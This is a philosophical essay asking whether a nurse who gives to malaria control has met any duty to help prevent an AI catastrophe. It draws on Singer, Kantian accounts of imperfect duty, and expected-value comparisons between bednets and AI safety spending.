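# Whether a duty to help with a serious risk is met by contributing to other causes

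## The question and the argument for an affirmative answer

Most moral philosophers hold that people have some duty to help others in need, but they have long disagreed about how much choice that duty leaves, including the choice of cause. There are more grave dangers in the world than any one person can help with, so everyone who helps with one neglects others. Can a person meet a duty to help with one danger by helping with another? The question arises for advanced artificial intelligence (AI) when people who already give a good deal of money or time to another cause hear that AI could cause a catastrophe and that everyone able to help prevent it ought to do so.

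Take a nurse who gives a tenth of her income to malaria control, where it pays for bednets. A friend tells her that she also has a duty to help prevent an AI catastrophe. She doesn't dispute the danger. Her answer is that she already does her share, and that he is free to pick AI just as she was free to pick malaria. Call this the substitution argument: a person meets a duty to help with one danger by giving enough help to another cause of comparable importance. Spelled out for the nurse, it runs:

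1. Her duty to help prevent an AI catastrophe is a duty of beneficence.
2. A duty of beneficence leaves the choice of cause open.
3. Malaria control is comparable in importance to preventing an AI catastrophe.
4. She has given enough.
5. So she has met the duty, and AI safety work is optional for her.

In premise 3, two causes are of comparable importance when neither is more important by enough to settle which one she must help. Her argument depends on all four premises. Premise 3 would look doubtful if her tenth went to restoring a church organ, and premise 4 would look doubtful if she had only ever put a pound in a collecting tin.

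### What kind of duty it is

A duty of beneficence is a duty to help others because they need it, not because one has harmed them, promised them something or holds an office. Someone who sees a stranger collapse in the street and phones for an ambulance is acting on this duty. Cullity, in *Beneficence*, defines beneficence as appropriately furthering other people's welfare from that motive, which excludes good done by accident. The nurse also has duties of a different sort. At work, as Cullity points out, she does not get to choose which of her patients she looks after, and she could hardly justify neglecting one by doing extra for another. Premise 1 amounts to the claim that she has no duty of this second sort concerning AI. She builds no AI systems, regulates none and has promised nobody anything about them, so any duty she has concerning AI must come from other people's need.

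Some philosophers deny that this duty exists. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Principle of Beneficence in Applied Ethics*, Bernard Gert held that moral rules only forbid causing harm, and that helping is an admirable ideal that becomes a duty only in special roles such as a doctor's. Murphy (2020), in *Help and beneficence*, describes a similar minimal position and notes that it has trouble with emergencies in which someone could save a stranger's life with little sacrifice. The substitution argument is for people who accept the duty. If Gert is right, the nurse doesn't need it, because she had no duty to meet.

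The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out an influential account on which a person has a duty to help when someone else could lose something basic, her action is necessary to prevent the loss and likely to do so, and her sacrifice is small compared with the benefit. The account includes actions that are necessary and effective only in combination with other people's. Without that provision, it would be hard to establish a duty to help with the risk from AI, since no nurse's donation will be decisive on its own.

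Philosophers also sort duties into perfect and imperfect. A perfect duty fixes what one must do and, often, for whom. Galvin (2025), in *Kant on Imperfect Duties*, gives the example of owing a colleague five dollars. The debtor can pay in cash or by cheque, but he must pay the full amount. An imperfect duty sets an end, such as other people's welfare, but leaves some choice, called latitude, about when, how, how much and for whom to act. A person with a free Saturday might serve that end at a hospital or at a food bank. Galvin finds two kinds of latitude in Kant, one over which helpful act to perform and one over how much to do. The nurse uses the first when she picks bednets over a food bank and the second when she stops at a tenth. Some of Kant's readers think that, roughly, she has the first kind but not the second.

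To discharge a duty is to do all that it requires, either on one occasion or over a life. Someone who drives a sick neighbour to hospital has discharged a duty for that evening and may well have another next week. The nurse makes the stronger claim that her tenth covers her for the year, perhaps for as long as she keeps giving it. It is not obvious that anyone can discharge an imperfect duty for that long.

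Two further terms come from the philosopher Theron Pummer. A requiring reason makes an act morally required unless something outweighs or blocks it. If a man is choking at the next table, that is a requiring reason to help him. A permitting reason is a consideration, such as personal sacrifice, that can make it permissible not to do what requiring reasons favour. If saving someone from a river would mean losing both legs, that is a permitting reason to stay on the bank. Sinclair, in *Effective Altruism and Requiring Reasons to Help Others*, says this framework is central to Pummer's book *The Rules of Rescue*, but doubts that Pummer can use it and stay as neutral between moral theories as he hopes. The terms still make the nurse's position easier to state. She admits that the AI danger gives her a requiring reason. She thinks that malaria gives her another of about the same weight, and that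 the sacrifice involved in acting fully on both gives her a permitting reason to do no more than she has done.

### Singer's principle and its clause

The phrase "comparable importance" goes back to the best-known argument for a demanding duty to help, in Singer's (1972) *Famine, Affluence, and Morality*. Singer wrote it in November 1971, when poverty, a cyclone and a civil war had turned at least nine million people in East Bengal into refugees. His principle is that if we can prevent something bad "without thereby sacrificing anything of comparable moral importance", we ought to do it. For example, a man who walks past a shallow pond and sees a child drowning ought to wade in, because muddy clothes are insignificant compared with a child's death. Singer then argued that neither distance nor the number of other people who could help makes a moral difference. He concluded that affluent people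 who do not give to famine relief are acting wrongly, even though their society would call them generous if they gave.

Singer's clause about comparable importance concerns what the helper gives up, though it is easy to read as a comparison between good causes. He explains that a person sacrifices something comparable if, to help, she would have to cause something comparably bad, do something wrong in itself, or fail to promote a moral good comparable in significance to the bad thing she could prevent. Giving up new clothes and restaurant meals involves none of these.

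Other causes are relevant because of the last item on that list. Suppose the nurse earns £35,000 and gives £3,500 to malaria control. If she could fund AI safety only by moving the £3,500, and if the money does about as much good where it is, then moving it would mean failing to promote a comparable good, so Singer's principle does not imply that she ought to move it. *Moral limits on the demands of beneficence?* includes this kind of substitution in its restatement of his conclusion, which is that we ought to donate to organisations such as Oxfam or do something else that is comparably efficient at saving lives.

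This does support the nurse, but less than she needs. Suppose the friend asks for £500 on top of what she already gives, and she would otherwise spend it on a sofa. She could then help the friend and still fund the bednets. She would give up only the sofa, and her donations don't make the sofa any more important. The clause protects the money she gives to malaria from a rival claim of about equal weight. It doesn't protect the other £31,500, so it cannot establish premise 4.

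It also does not help someone who gives to neither AI safety nor malaria control. If she would otherwise spend the money on herself, giving to either cause would mean sacrificing only that spending, so Singer's principle requires her to give to one of them. She cannot refuse to fund each on the ground that the other matters as much, because a cause counts as something she would sacrifice only if she is already helping it or is about to.

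Singer would reject premise 4. He thought that we ought to keep giving until a further gift would cause as much suffering to ourselves or our dependants as it would relieve, and the nurse could give much more than a tenth of her pay before reaching that point. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that he later suggested it might be wiser to advocate a lower standard in public, such as 10 per cent of income, which he described as the minimum people ought to do. He did not give up the stronger principle, so meeting the lower standard doesn't show that the nurse has done enough.

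A weaker version of the principle says that if we can prevent something very bad without sacrificing anything morally significant, we ought to do it. Singer offered it to show that even a principle nobody could deny would change most affluent people's lives. But because bednets are morally significant, this version would let the nurse refuse to move her £3,500 even if AI safety were far more important, and her argument would not need premise 3. That seems to make the duty too easy to avoid, since a donor who keeps a small museum open could say much the same, provided that museums have some moral significance. In a postscript to the article, Singer conceded that the principle is too weak for this reason.

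Neither version defines what is morally significant. Singer deliberately left that to his readers, since a full account would take a whole ethical theory. Pummer, in *Risky Giving*, counts this as a merit. A reader can hold that a heavy loss to herself or her family, or stealing in order to give, would be nearly as significant as preventing something very bad, and still conclude that she ought to give to effective charities. Two people can also both accept Singer's principle but disagree about the nurse, if one counts the strain of living on less as a serious loss and the other does not.

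Singer considered people who would rather support another cause. Critics of famine relief said that it only postponed starvation unless population growth slowed. He answered that, if they were right, they ought to be doing all they could for population control. Their point affected where the money should go, but not the duty to give it. In the postscript he added that aid should be of whatever type is most effective. So he agrees with the nurse that no particular fund has a claim on her, which is much of premise 2. But she may not welcome his reason, because it makes the choice depend on the evidence about what works. If AI safety turned out to be clearly the more effective use of £3,500, then by Singer's reasoning the money should go there.

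### What the friend is asking for

AI safety work is research, policy work, funding or public action meant to lower the chance of catastrophe from advanced AI. Some people make a career of it, for instance by studying how to get AI systems to do what their developers intend, testing systems for dangerous abilities, or drafting and enforcing government rules. Others fund this work. Anyone can speak out publicly, and that may be all the friend has in mind. In 1971 Singer complained that people had not sent large sums to Bengal, written to their parliamentary representatives or demonstrated in the streets. He said he would sympathise with someone who thought campaigning more important than giving.

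The nurse's defence depends on which of these the friend wants. Retraining as a researcher would take years and probably most of what she now gives to the malaria programme. Writing to her representative would take an evening and wouldn't reduce her giving. She can't appeal to Singer's clause as a reason not to write the letter, so she has to argue that she has already done enough.

Developers train AI systems on data instead of writing out their behaviour line by line, and they cannot yet reliably check what a system will do in circumstances unlike its training. Meanwhile, the systems are growing more capable, and people are letting them act with less supervision. Many researchers worry that a very capable system with unintended aims would be hard to correct or stop, or that people would deliberately use one to do enormous harm. Other researchers think these dangers are unlikely or far off.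 The nurse has granted the friend that the danger is grave, but she can't ignore this disagreement, because the size of the danger bears on premise 3.

### Best, permissible and blameworthy

When the friend says that she "should" do something about AI, he might mean that AI safety is the best use of her money. She can agree without giving up her argument, which concludes only that AI safety work is optional. Many philosophers think it is permissible to do less than the best. In Pummer's example, the world might be better if you gave a kidney to a stranger, but intuitively it would not be wrong to keep it. Consequentialists of the kind he describes disagree, because they think an act is wrong whenever it fails to bring about the best available outcome. On their view, the nurse may choose between malaria and AI only if both would lead to equally good outcomes.

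If the friend means that it is wrong of her to leave AI alone, he is denying her conclusion and needs to object to one of the four premises. But people who say this sort of thing are often also blaming someone, and blame needs a separate argument. Pummer, in *Impermissible yet Praiseworthy*, describes a person who rescues some strangers at great personal sacrifice when she could have rescued more. He argues that in some such cases she acts impermissibly but still deserves praise overall, even more than if she had permissibly rescued no one. Galvin reads Kant in a compatible way: failing to help on some occasion shows at most a lack of virtue, and a person becomes culpable when she makes it her principle not to help. A nurse who gives away a tenth of her income has plainly not adopted that principle. One of her premises could still be false. The friend would then be right that she ought to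 do something about AI, but he would not have shown that she deserves blame.

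## Why a general duty to help does not name a cause

A duty to help other people does not by itself require helping them in one particular way. Even if the friend convinces the nurse that she must do something about the grave dangers other people face, he still has to explain why she must do AI safety work. Philosophers have argued over the same gap in disputes about medical research and voting.

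### Medical research and voting

In *Scientific research is a moral duty*, Harris (2005) argued that people have a duty to support medical research and to take part in it, for example by volunteering for studies. He argued partly from a duty of rescue. Research prevents serious harm, and he thought anyone who can help prevent serious harm at a reasonable risk and burden to themselves ought to do so. He also argued from fairness, on the grounds that nearly everyone benefits from studies that other people volunteered for, and someone who takes the benefits without contributing is a free rider.

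In *Participation in biomedical research is an imperfect moral duty* (2007), Shapshay and Pimple agreed that research is an important social good, but denied that beneficence or fairness requires people to contribute to research in particular. In their view, people must help others in need and must reciprocate when others have made sacrifices for the public good, but are free to choose when, where and how. A man who takes a blood-pressure drug that volunteers tested could presumably reciprocate by joining a lifeboat crew. This extends the nurse's second premise from beneficence to fairness.

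In *John Harris' argument for a duty to research* (2007), Brassington also argued that Harris had failed to establish the duty. Even if taking part in research is a way of rescuing people, there are other ways, and someone might have good reason to put those first. He argued that people who stay out of studies are not free riders, because they pay for medical advances through taxes or insurance. He added that the rescue and free-rider arguments conflict. A rescuer expects nothing in return, so if research is a rescue, the people it saves owe nothing for it.

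Chan and Harris (2008), in *Free Riders and Pious Sons*, replied to these objections that people have an obligation to support research, as they do with any form of rescue, and that a competing obligation doesn't cancel it. They had not claimed that research was the only form of rescue or the most urgent. Suppose a woman on her way to take part in a study sees a child drowning in a pond. She should miss the appointment to save the child, but go back to the study the next day, when no child is in the pond. They also didn't think that paying for research fulfills the obligation. If everyone at a beach has paid for a lifeguard, and he has wandered off when a swimmer gets into trouble, the payment doesn't excuse anyone from attempting a rescue.

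Chan and Harris have a good case that research gives people what Pummer calls a requiring reason, and that this reason survives their helping elsewhere. The nurse can accept the same about AI, since she has already admitted that the danger gives her a requiring reason, and buying bednets does not remove that reason. But every other grave danger gives her one too, and Chan and Harris concede that nobody has the resources to act on them all. They answer that forms of rescue seldom compete in practice, since someone who takes part in a study may be no less likely to give to Oxfam. That holds for an afternoon spent in a study or a letter to a member of parliament, but the nurse can spend her £3,500 only once.

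The lifeguard case is harder to apply to the nurse. If a duty lasted as long as anyone still needed the help, she would not have met it even for malaria, which still kills people. Chan and Harris accept that duties of this kind are open-ended, but they also want each person's share to be proportionate to the burden on her, and they allow that a bystander who can't swim may meet his social obligations in other ways. So they permit some substitution, at least for people badly placed to give the help in question. A nurse with no technical training might say she is like the non-swimmer when it comes to AI, though that would hardly excuse her from giving money. Brassington (2011), in *Defending the duty to research?*, was not persuaded by their defence.

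The friend could also use the argument from fairness to defeat premise 1. If the nurse owed a contribution to AI safety in return for benefits she had accepted, her duty would not be one of beneficence, and giving to malaria control might not meet it. Shapshay and Pimple would disagree, since they let people repay such debts through other public goods. A more basic difficulty is finding a benefit that the nurse has accepted. Harris could point to treatments that nearly everyone has used, but the friend wants help in preventing a future catastrophe, and it is hard to name a benefit of AI safety work that the nurse has already enjoyed without paying for it. Perhaps the software on her ward is more reliable because somebody tested it, but then the hospital has paid the supplier. So premise 1 looks fairly secure for someone in her position.

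The dispute about voting is similar. In *Is There a Duty to Vote?* (2000), Loren Lomasky and Geoffrey Brennan rejected the usual arguments for such a duty. One of these is that democracy would collapse if nobody voted. They replied that everybody would starve if nobody farmed, but this does not give each person a duty to farm. Jason Brennan argued in *The Ethics of Voting* (2011) that people can fulfil whatever duties they have to society without taking part in politics, for instance by doing useful work or volunteering. A duty to vote does not follow merely from the fact that voting is one way to support a goal that citizens ought to support.

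Julia Maskivker, in *The Duty to Vote* (2019), defends the duty by treating voting with reasonable care as a form of Good Samaritan help, because voters can together spare other people the injustices of bad government and each gives up very little to do it. In her view, doing good elsewhere does not excuse anyone from help that is this easy to give. Her opponents can answer that a single vote almost never changes a result, so an hour at a food bank may well do more good. Even if she is right, her argument depends on voting being easy, and it wouldn't oblige anyone to stand for office. Applied to AI, the argument supports the friend if he wants the nurse to think about the danger when she votes, but it gives him little support if he wants her tenth.

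### Kant and the freedom to choose

In both disputes, one side relies on the idea that a duty can be binding and still leave people a choice. Explanations of how this is possible usually start with Kant's account of beneficence. In the *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals*, he imagines a man who considers a policy of never helping anyone. The man can conceive of a world in which everybody follows this policy, but he cannot rationally will it, because he would sometimes need help himself and would have willed that nobody give it. As Galvin points out, this argument rules out one policy without settling which to adopt instead. A person could still help whenever she can, or only up to the point where helping becomes a serious burden.

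In the later *Metaphysics of Morals*, Kant says we must take other people's happiness as an end of our own. People who share an end may pursue it quite differently, as two people who both aim to be good fathers may do. This is why Kant holds that the moral law here governs maxims, which are roughly a person's policies, rather than specific actions.

Thomas Hill, in *Kant on Imperfect Duty and Supererogation* (1971), distinguished grades of latitude in duties. Some duties let a person judge only whether they apply to her situation. Others also let her choose among several ways of acting on them. The widest duties also let her pass over an opportunity because she would rather do something else, provided she is ready to act on other occasions. Hill put beneficence among the widest. The nurse needs this widest latitude if she skips a month's donation to go on holiday, whereas asking whether a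 nurse can do anything useful about AI at all requires only the narrowest.

Jens Timmermann and Pauline Kleingeld think that Kant lets us decline a chance to help only when another duty stands in the way, a reading Galvin calls rigorist. In Kleingeld's example, a student may put helping others on hold while she studies for her exams, because she also has a duty to develop her talents, but she must stop studying to help an injured hiker. She may not decline to help because she would rather watch a film. Timmermann adds that for Kant no other kind of value counts against moral value, so the film gives her no reason not to help.

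Both rely heavily on one sentence, in which Kant says that we should take a wide duty not as permission to make exceptions but "only as a permission to limit one maxim of duty by another". Galvin replies that the sentence before it gives people latitude over how much to do as well as how to do it, without that restriction. He reads the case of one duty limiting another as an example of how a person can pass up a chance to help without giving up the end. He also asks why Kant would call this a permission, since a person is obliged, not merely permitted, to follow a weightier duty that stands in the way. That is a good argument, but "only" would be an odd word for introducing one example among others, and the rigorists can fairly object on that ground.

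Who is right matters less for premise 2 than one might expect, because even a rigorist like Timmermann lets the donor choose the recipient. He writes that a person who ought to help can give to Oxfam or to the German charity Brot für die Welt, since both are effective, but "part with your money you must". However, he allows this choice because he considers the two charities equivalent means to an end that morality requires, and they also do rather similar work. He could extend the choice to malaria control and AI safety only if those were equivalent too, which is close to what the nurse claims in premise 3. The dispute matters more for premise 4, since a rigorist would tell the nurse to give away the £500 she had set aside for a sofa, unless she had some other duty to spend it on.

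### Whether to help and how to help

Mejia (2020), in *Which Duties of Beneficence Should Agents Discharge on Behalf of Principals?*, argues that people fail to distinguish two freedoms when they talk about imperfect duties. Discretion is the freedom to decide, partly by one's own inclinations, whether to help on a particular occasion. Latitude, which he uses in a narrower sense than usual, is the freedom to choose how, when and whom to help once one has decided to. We have both freedoms in ordinary charity but neither when a child is drowning. Suppose a foreigner asks for directions and you are the only passer-by who speaks his language. Mejia thinks you have discretion, since you may sometimes walk on, though you would be callous if you always did. But you have almost no latitude, because if you do help, you have to give him directions right then.

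Timmermann's donor must give but may choose between the charities, so he has latitude without discretion. The nurse's second premise requires the same latitude. When she says that she gave to malaria control instead, she is claiming latitude over whom to help. If she says that she doesn't feel like helping with AI this year, she is claiming discretion over whether to help, and her malaria donation has little bearing on that claim, because any generally helpful person could make it. The two answers are easy to confuse in conversation, but only the first is a substitution, and she can give it even if the rigorists are right that she has no discretion.

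*Perfect and Imperfect Duty* (2022) offers one explanation of why the nurse has latitude over whom to help, and it doesn't depend on any permission to please oneself. A duty to help requires judgements that a duty not to steal does not, because a person can avoid stealing from anyone but can't help everyone at once. She has to decide whom to help and how to fit the help in with her other duties. In the paper's example, the tide is rising around three men on separate rocks, and the rescuer has time to reach only two. None of the three has a claim to be saved ahead of the others. The paper assumes that this latitude does not include permission to stop because one has done enough for now. Likewise, nobody threatened by malaria or by AI can claim the nurse's £3,500 ahead of everyone else, which supports premise 2. But the example gives no ground for stopping at one man when there is time to reach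 two.

Other philosophers explain latitude by what it does for the giver. Mejia reports the view that wide duties of charity leave people room to express themselves morally. One person cares especially about children and gives to them, while another gives to the elderly, and each gift expresses something about the giver that it wouldn't if a committee had assigned the cause. This view supports the choice of a nurse who gives to malaria work because she once cared for malaria patients. Effective altruists, who think donors should do as much good as they can, would object that a patient gains nothing from the donor's self-expression, and Mejia partly agrees. He says that the giver can't be guided only by her preferences and must also consider what people need and how effective her help will be. If so, some reasons for choosing a cause are not good enough.

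### Three accounts of what the nurse owes

One could build the choice into the duty by writing it as a list of options. *Imperfect Duties, Group Obligations, and Beneficence* (Schroeder 2013) gives the example of a person who must give $1,000 to Oxfam, give $2,000 to the Red Cross, or spend 50 hours volunteering at a food bank. The nurse would like a list that includes malaria control. But the philosopher Michael Stocker objected that every duty is a list if one looks closely. A debtor can pay in large notes or small ones, and we don't normally call his duty imperfect. A list also doesn't explain why anything is on it. Noggle, Schroeder and Portmore each explain the choice, and they would give the nurse different advice.

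Noggle (2009), in *Give Till It Hurts?*, holds that each person must make other people's welfare one of her ultimate ends. By this he means an end she pursues for its own sake and that is so central to her life that she could not seriously consider giving it up, as a parent could not give up caring about a child. Having an ultimate end does not require taking every chance to promote it. In one of Noggle's examples, Jane says that restoring her old bungalow is important to her. She can skip some good opportunities to work on it, and she can leave it for a long time if her job is exhausting. But if she had plenty of time and money and never touched the house, we would start to doubt that she cared about it.

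The nurse does well by this test. She has given away a tenth of her income, and someone who was only pretending to care would probably have stopped much sooner. The end is also the welfare of people in general, not of people with a particular disease. But Noggle finds it difficult to see how anyone could have this end without giving significant priority to those whose welfare faces the greatest threats, and he expects people who have it to favour organisations that do the most good with what they receive. The friend can cite this against her. The nurse can reply that malaria is among the greatest threats to the people who live with it, and that she can give significant priority to those under the greatest threat without giving them absolute priority.

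Schroeder gives a different explanation, in which the duty belongs first to a group, such as a whole society. Suppose the members of a piano trio rehearse at David's house and agree to paint it in return. One falls ill, and David comes home to find a third of the house unpainted. The other two can't satisfy him by saying that each of them did a third, because the trio owed him a painted house. Similarly, a society might owe it to the hungry to feed all of them, and its members would not have met that duty just because each had done some fixed share.

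To carry out such a duty, a group needs a plan, including for what happens when some members don't do their part. There are usually several reasonable plans. A society could respond to a shortage of donations by taxing people, by offering incentives to those who have not given, or by asking the generous to give more. Drawing on results in the theory of group decisions, Schroeder argues that nobody can work out the group's choice by adding up what its members think. For example, three directors may agree that their company must cut costs, but each support a different cut and reject the other two, so a majority rejects every cut. They have to talk it over and settle on one. Until a society has done the same, there is no fact about what its plan is, so nobody has an assigned part in it. This gives each individual latitude, because she is bound only to do what every reasonable plan would require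 of her.

On this account, the nurse can reasonably refuse to give her £3,500 to AI safety. Under some reasonable plans, she would pay for bednets while other people dealt with AI, and she does not owe the money to AI safety unless society has adopted a different plan. But Schroeder also thinks that when a group fails in its duty because it lacks a plan, its members must take steps to get it organised, such as voting, lobbying or protesting. If society has a duty to prevent an AI catastrophe and no workable plan for doing so, the nurse must help it get one. Paying for bednets does not help with that. Writing to her representative helps a little, so the friend would have a good claim to a letter.

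But the nurse should hesitate before adopting this account. Schroeder doesn't claim to have shown that any group has a duty of beneficence. He also says that his account probably won't help if people's need alone is enough to create the duty. Individuals would then have the duty as well as the group, and the individual duty could be as demanding as Singer's. In premise 1, the nurse said that her duty came from other people's need, so she would need another basis for the group's duty before she could use Schroeder's explanation of her latitude.

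Portmore, in *Latitude, Supererogation, and Imperfect Duties* (2023), argues that a person fulfils an imperfect duty by forming certain attitudes. She must at least have the attitudes needed to count as having the required end, and she goes beyond the duty by forming better ones. The nurse's gifts would then be evidence that she fulfils the duty, but they would not be what fulfils it. If she set up a standing order ten years ago and has since stopped caring what happens to anyone, she no longer does what the duty requires, even though the bednets still arrive. A neighbour who has no money but would gladly help if he could may be fulfilling it. Schroeder counts this sort of result as an advantage of accounts based on people's policies or dispositions, because they apply even to the very poor.

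If Portmore is right, the substitution argument needs restating. The nurse can move money from one cause to another, but she can't make up for not caring about one group of people by caring more about another. She doesn't need to, because if she cares about people's welfare in general, she already cares about the people an AI catastrophe would kill, who may include some of those her bednets protect. She has a single duty, and whether she meets it depends on whether she has the right attitudes.

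That leaves the friend's practical question unanswered. Schroeder complains that accounts based on dispositions only move the problem, because we still have to say what a person with the right disposition would do. Here, we would have to say whether someone who cared enough about other people would write the letter. Portmore maintains that imperfect duties leave the right amount of latitude over which ends to pursue, when, and to what extent. The nurse and her friend could both accept this and still disagree about the letter. Noggle doesn't think a sharp line is possible, and this doesn't trouble him. He says we can usually tell whether a graduate student is serious about philosophy without knowing how many articles a serious student must read.

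### Ignoring the largest threat

So far the nurse has granted only that the danger from AI is grave. Suppose she also tells her friend that she believes AI is the largest threat to other people's welfare, but that she never thinks about it and doesn't intend to. Could other people's welfare still be one of her ends?

There is a good case that someone cannot have the happiness of others as an end while ignoring the most serious threat to it, because a person who has an end pays attention to what threatens it. Hill, whom Noggle quotes, describes the happiness of others as a "serious, major, continually relevant, life-shaping end", and an end is not continually relevant to someone who refuses to think about the worst thing that could happen to it. Imagine a mother who takes great trouble over her son's diet but ignores a lump on his neck, which she believes to be the most serious danger to his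 health. Even if she spent hours a week on his meals and told us that nutrition was her cause, we would wonder whether his health was really her aim. Mejia also holds that a giver who takes no account of need exceeds her latitude.

The nurse's best reply is that a threat can be large even if she can do little to reduce it. The mother can take her son to a doctor this afternoon, but the nurse has no comparable step. Her £3,500 will buy hundreds of bednets, whereas she may have no idea whether it would change the chance of an AI catastrophe at all. Other people's welfare also differs from one boy's health because she promotes it whenever she helps any of a great many people. Noggle says that someone can be committed to beneficence without helping every needy person, just as someone can be committed to philosophy without reading every philosophy article. He also allows people to favour an end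 they are well placed to promote. In his example, Amy wants equally to restore her old car and to tour Europe. If her job leaves her with free evenings but very little money, we expect her to work on the car.

This reply is a convincing defence of declining to help with AI, but not of ignoring it, because the nurse can't know that she would make little difference unless she has looked into it. Amy, by contrast, has checked her bank balance. The nurse could ask her friend what an AI safety organisation would do with £3,500, and spend an evening finding out whether his answer is plausible. If she concludes that the money does about as much good spent on bednets, she can go on buying them, and nobody could infer from this that she doesn't care about other people.

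Premise 2 is therefore true, with a qualification. The duty of beneficence names no cause, so the friend can't derive a duty to do AI safety work from a duty to help people. But it does limit the nurse's acceptable reasons for turning a cause down. If she believes that another danger is larger, she can't dismiss it just because she already has a cause, though she can if she has some grounds for believing she would do no more good there. She might instead find that her money would do far more good in AI safety, but want to stay with malaria because of the patients she once looked after. Mejia would give that attachment limited weight. Whether it could justify her choice would depend on how large the difference was, and to judge that she needs a way to compare a disease that kills people every year with a catastrophe that may never happen.

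## What makes another cause comparably important

The nurse's third premise is that malaria control is comparable in importance to preventing an AI catastrophe. She could test this by comparing the size of the two problems, the good that one more pound would do against each, or the good that she in particular could do, and these comparisons can lead to different conclusions.

Malaria kills around 600,000 people a year, most of them children under five in sub-Saharan Africa, according to *Our Top Charities* by GiveWell, which looks for the charities that save or improve the most lives per dollar. At that rate, malaria would kill about 44 million people by 2100. An AI catastrophe that killed everyone would kill about 8 billion. Multiplying that number by the probability of the catastrophe gives the expected deaths from AI, which equal those from malaria when the probability is a little over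 0.5 per cent. For someone who puts the probability at 5 per cent, the expected deaths from AI are about nine times those from malaria, but at 0.1 per cent they are less than a fifth.

But a threat can be large even if the nurse can do little to reduce it, so she needs to know what the next gift would achieve. GiveWell (2021) gives the example of a charity that could spend $1 million on nets where malaria is worst, saving 200 lives at $5,000 each, and then $2 million where there is less malaria, saving 250 lives at $8,000 each. The average cost is about $6,700 per life, but a donor who gives after the first million saves lives at $8,000 each. Similarly, an early grant for AI safety might pay for a test that nobody had run, and a later one for a slightly longer report on the results.

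How much good a person can do depends on what she has to offer. The nurse could probably achieve more on a vaccination programme than as an AI researcher, whereas a civil servant who drafts technology regulation might do more about AI in a month than she could about malaria in a career. The good done by a donation depends less on who gives it, though other funders may react to the gift. Suppose GiveWell has $15 million for two programmes, and would fill a $5 million gap for vitamin A supplements before giving the rest to bednets. If you send $50 to the vitamin A programme, GiveWell needs to send it $50 less, and the extra $50 goes to bednets, an effect GiveWell calls "funging".

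Since the duty of beneficence is a duty to do something for people, premise 3 should be about the good that the particular helper can do. For someone who gives only money, that is close to the good their next pound would do. So the premise can be true for the nurse and false for the civil servant, even though both face the same two dangers.

### Counting only people now alive

Suppose that spending S on AI safety lowers the probability of a catastrophe that would kill N people by d. The spending averts dN deaths in expectation, at a cost of S/(dN) each. If S is $1 billion, N is 8 billion, and d is 0.01 percentage points, the spending averts 800,000 deaths in expectation, at $1,250 each. If a global health charity can save a life for $5,000, spending $1 billion on AI safety is equally cost-effective when d is 0.0025 percentage points. Above that value, AI safety saves more lives per dollar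 in expectation, even if we ignore everyone who has yet to be born.

GiveWell's current figures for the cost of saving a life range from $3,500 for vitamin A supplements to $5,500 for the bednets that the nurse pays for. The break-even value of d is about 0.0023 percentage points when the comparison is with bednets and about 0.0036 when it is with vitamin A. These costs are averages over grants from 2022 to 2024, and saving the next life will probably cost more, because GiveWell fills the most cost-effective funding gaps first.

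At $5,500 a life, the nurse's £3,500 saves a little under one life a year. If d were 0.01 percentage points per billion dollars, and her gift had a proportional share of that effect, giving to AI safety instead would avert between three and four deaths in expectation. That expectation comes from a roughly one in two billion chance of preventing the catastrophe.

Years of life may also be a better unit than deaths. Lewis (2018) used them in *The person-affecting value of existential risk reduction*, assuming that the average living person is 38 and has 32.5 years left. A child saved by a bednet might have 65 years left. Counting years therefore doubles the break-even value of d against bednets, to about 0.0045 percentage points. The value is higher still if the catastrophe is decades away, because people alive now would have fewer years left to lose by then. Lewis still thought that fairly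 small reductions in the chance of extinction could be highly cost-effective.

All of this depends on d, which nobody has measured. GiveWell can draw on many high-quality studies of bednets, but nobody can test an AI safety programme by comparing worlds with and without it. One can list the steps by which a grant might reduce the risk and guess a probability for each, but *Thresholds for funding existential risk interventions* warns that the result records the estimator's own beliefs, which may not convince anyone else and which even the estimator may not trust.

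For example, *Prioritizing x-risks may require caring about future people* guesses that $10 billion might cut existential risk by one percentage point, and that cutting it by another point might take $100 billion or more. (An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of permanent ruin of humanity's prospects.) If every such catastrophe killed everyone, the first point would cost $125 per expected death averted and the second at least $1,250. Bednets cost more than either of these figures per death averted. But if the guess is fifty times too optimistic, bednets would cost less per death averted than even the first point.

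The value of d could even be negative. Research that makes AI systems easier to control may also make them more profitable, and so speed up their development. A commenter on *What is the expected value of working on AI safety?* advised against starting a career in AI safety without a theory of why past safety work has done harm and how to avoid doing more. The commenter also doubted one of the estimate's inputs, a forecast dated January 2026 that seemed to come from 2023.

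Estimates in this field also go out of date quickly. A contributor to *Is there an AI safety GiveWell?* points out that a line of research can come into fashion and go out again within a few years, and that an election can sharply reduce the value of an organisation that works with one political party. One of the studies GiveWell relies on took eight years, longer than most of the AI safety field has existed.

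Large estimates of what society ought to spend on AI risk do not settle the comparison either. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, the economist Charles Jones notes that American policymakers value a life at about $10 million, which implies that avoiding a 1 per cent risk of death is worth $100,000 per person. He thinks the United States should spend at least 1 per cent of its GDP on reducing the risk, though he says he can't give the exact number (Stanford GSB, 2026). This is a good argument for spending less on other things and more on AI safety. But bednets save lives for less than a thousandth of $10 million, so by the same standard they should get far more money too, and the nurse can agree with Jones without cancelling her standing order.

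### Counting future people

The expected number of lives saved can become very large if the nurse also counts future people. A commenter on *Microdooms averted by working on AI safety* supposed that a typical AI safety researcher might lower existential risk by 31 millionths over a career. That would save about 250,000 lives in expectation, counting only the 8 billion people now alive. The commenter then assumed that 10^36 people could eventually live in the Milky Way, and arrived at about 10^31 lives. On that second estimate, premise 3 fails for malaria control and nearly every other cause.

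But the calculation assumes that if we avoid a catastrophe now, nothing later will prevent those people from existing. David Thorstad drops this assumption in *High risk, low reward*. His simplest model, taken from the philosopher Toby Ord, gives every century of human existence the same value v and the same risk r of extinction. The expected value of the future is then v(1 − r)/r, which equals the value of only four centuries if r is 20 per cent, but nearly a thousand if r is 0.1 per cent.

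Suppose someone cuts this century's risk by a fraction f, from r to (1 − f)r, and leaves later risks unchanged. Humanity's chance of surviving the century rises by fr, and surviving it is worth v/r, which is the value of one century plus the expected value of all those after it. The gain is therefore fr × v/r, or fv, which doesn't depend on r. When r is high, there is more risk to remove, but something else will probably kill us before long, so surviving this century is worth less. Since f can't be more than 1, even eliminating this century's risk is worth no more than one century of human existence.

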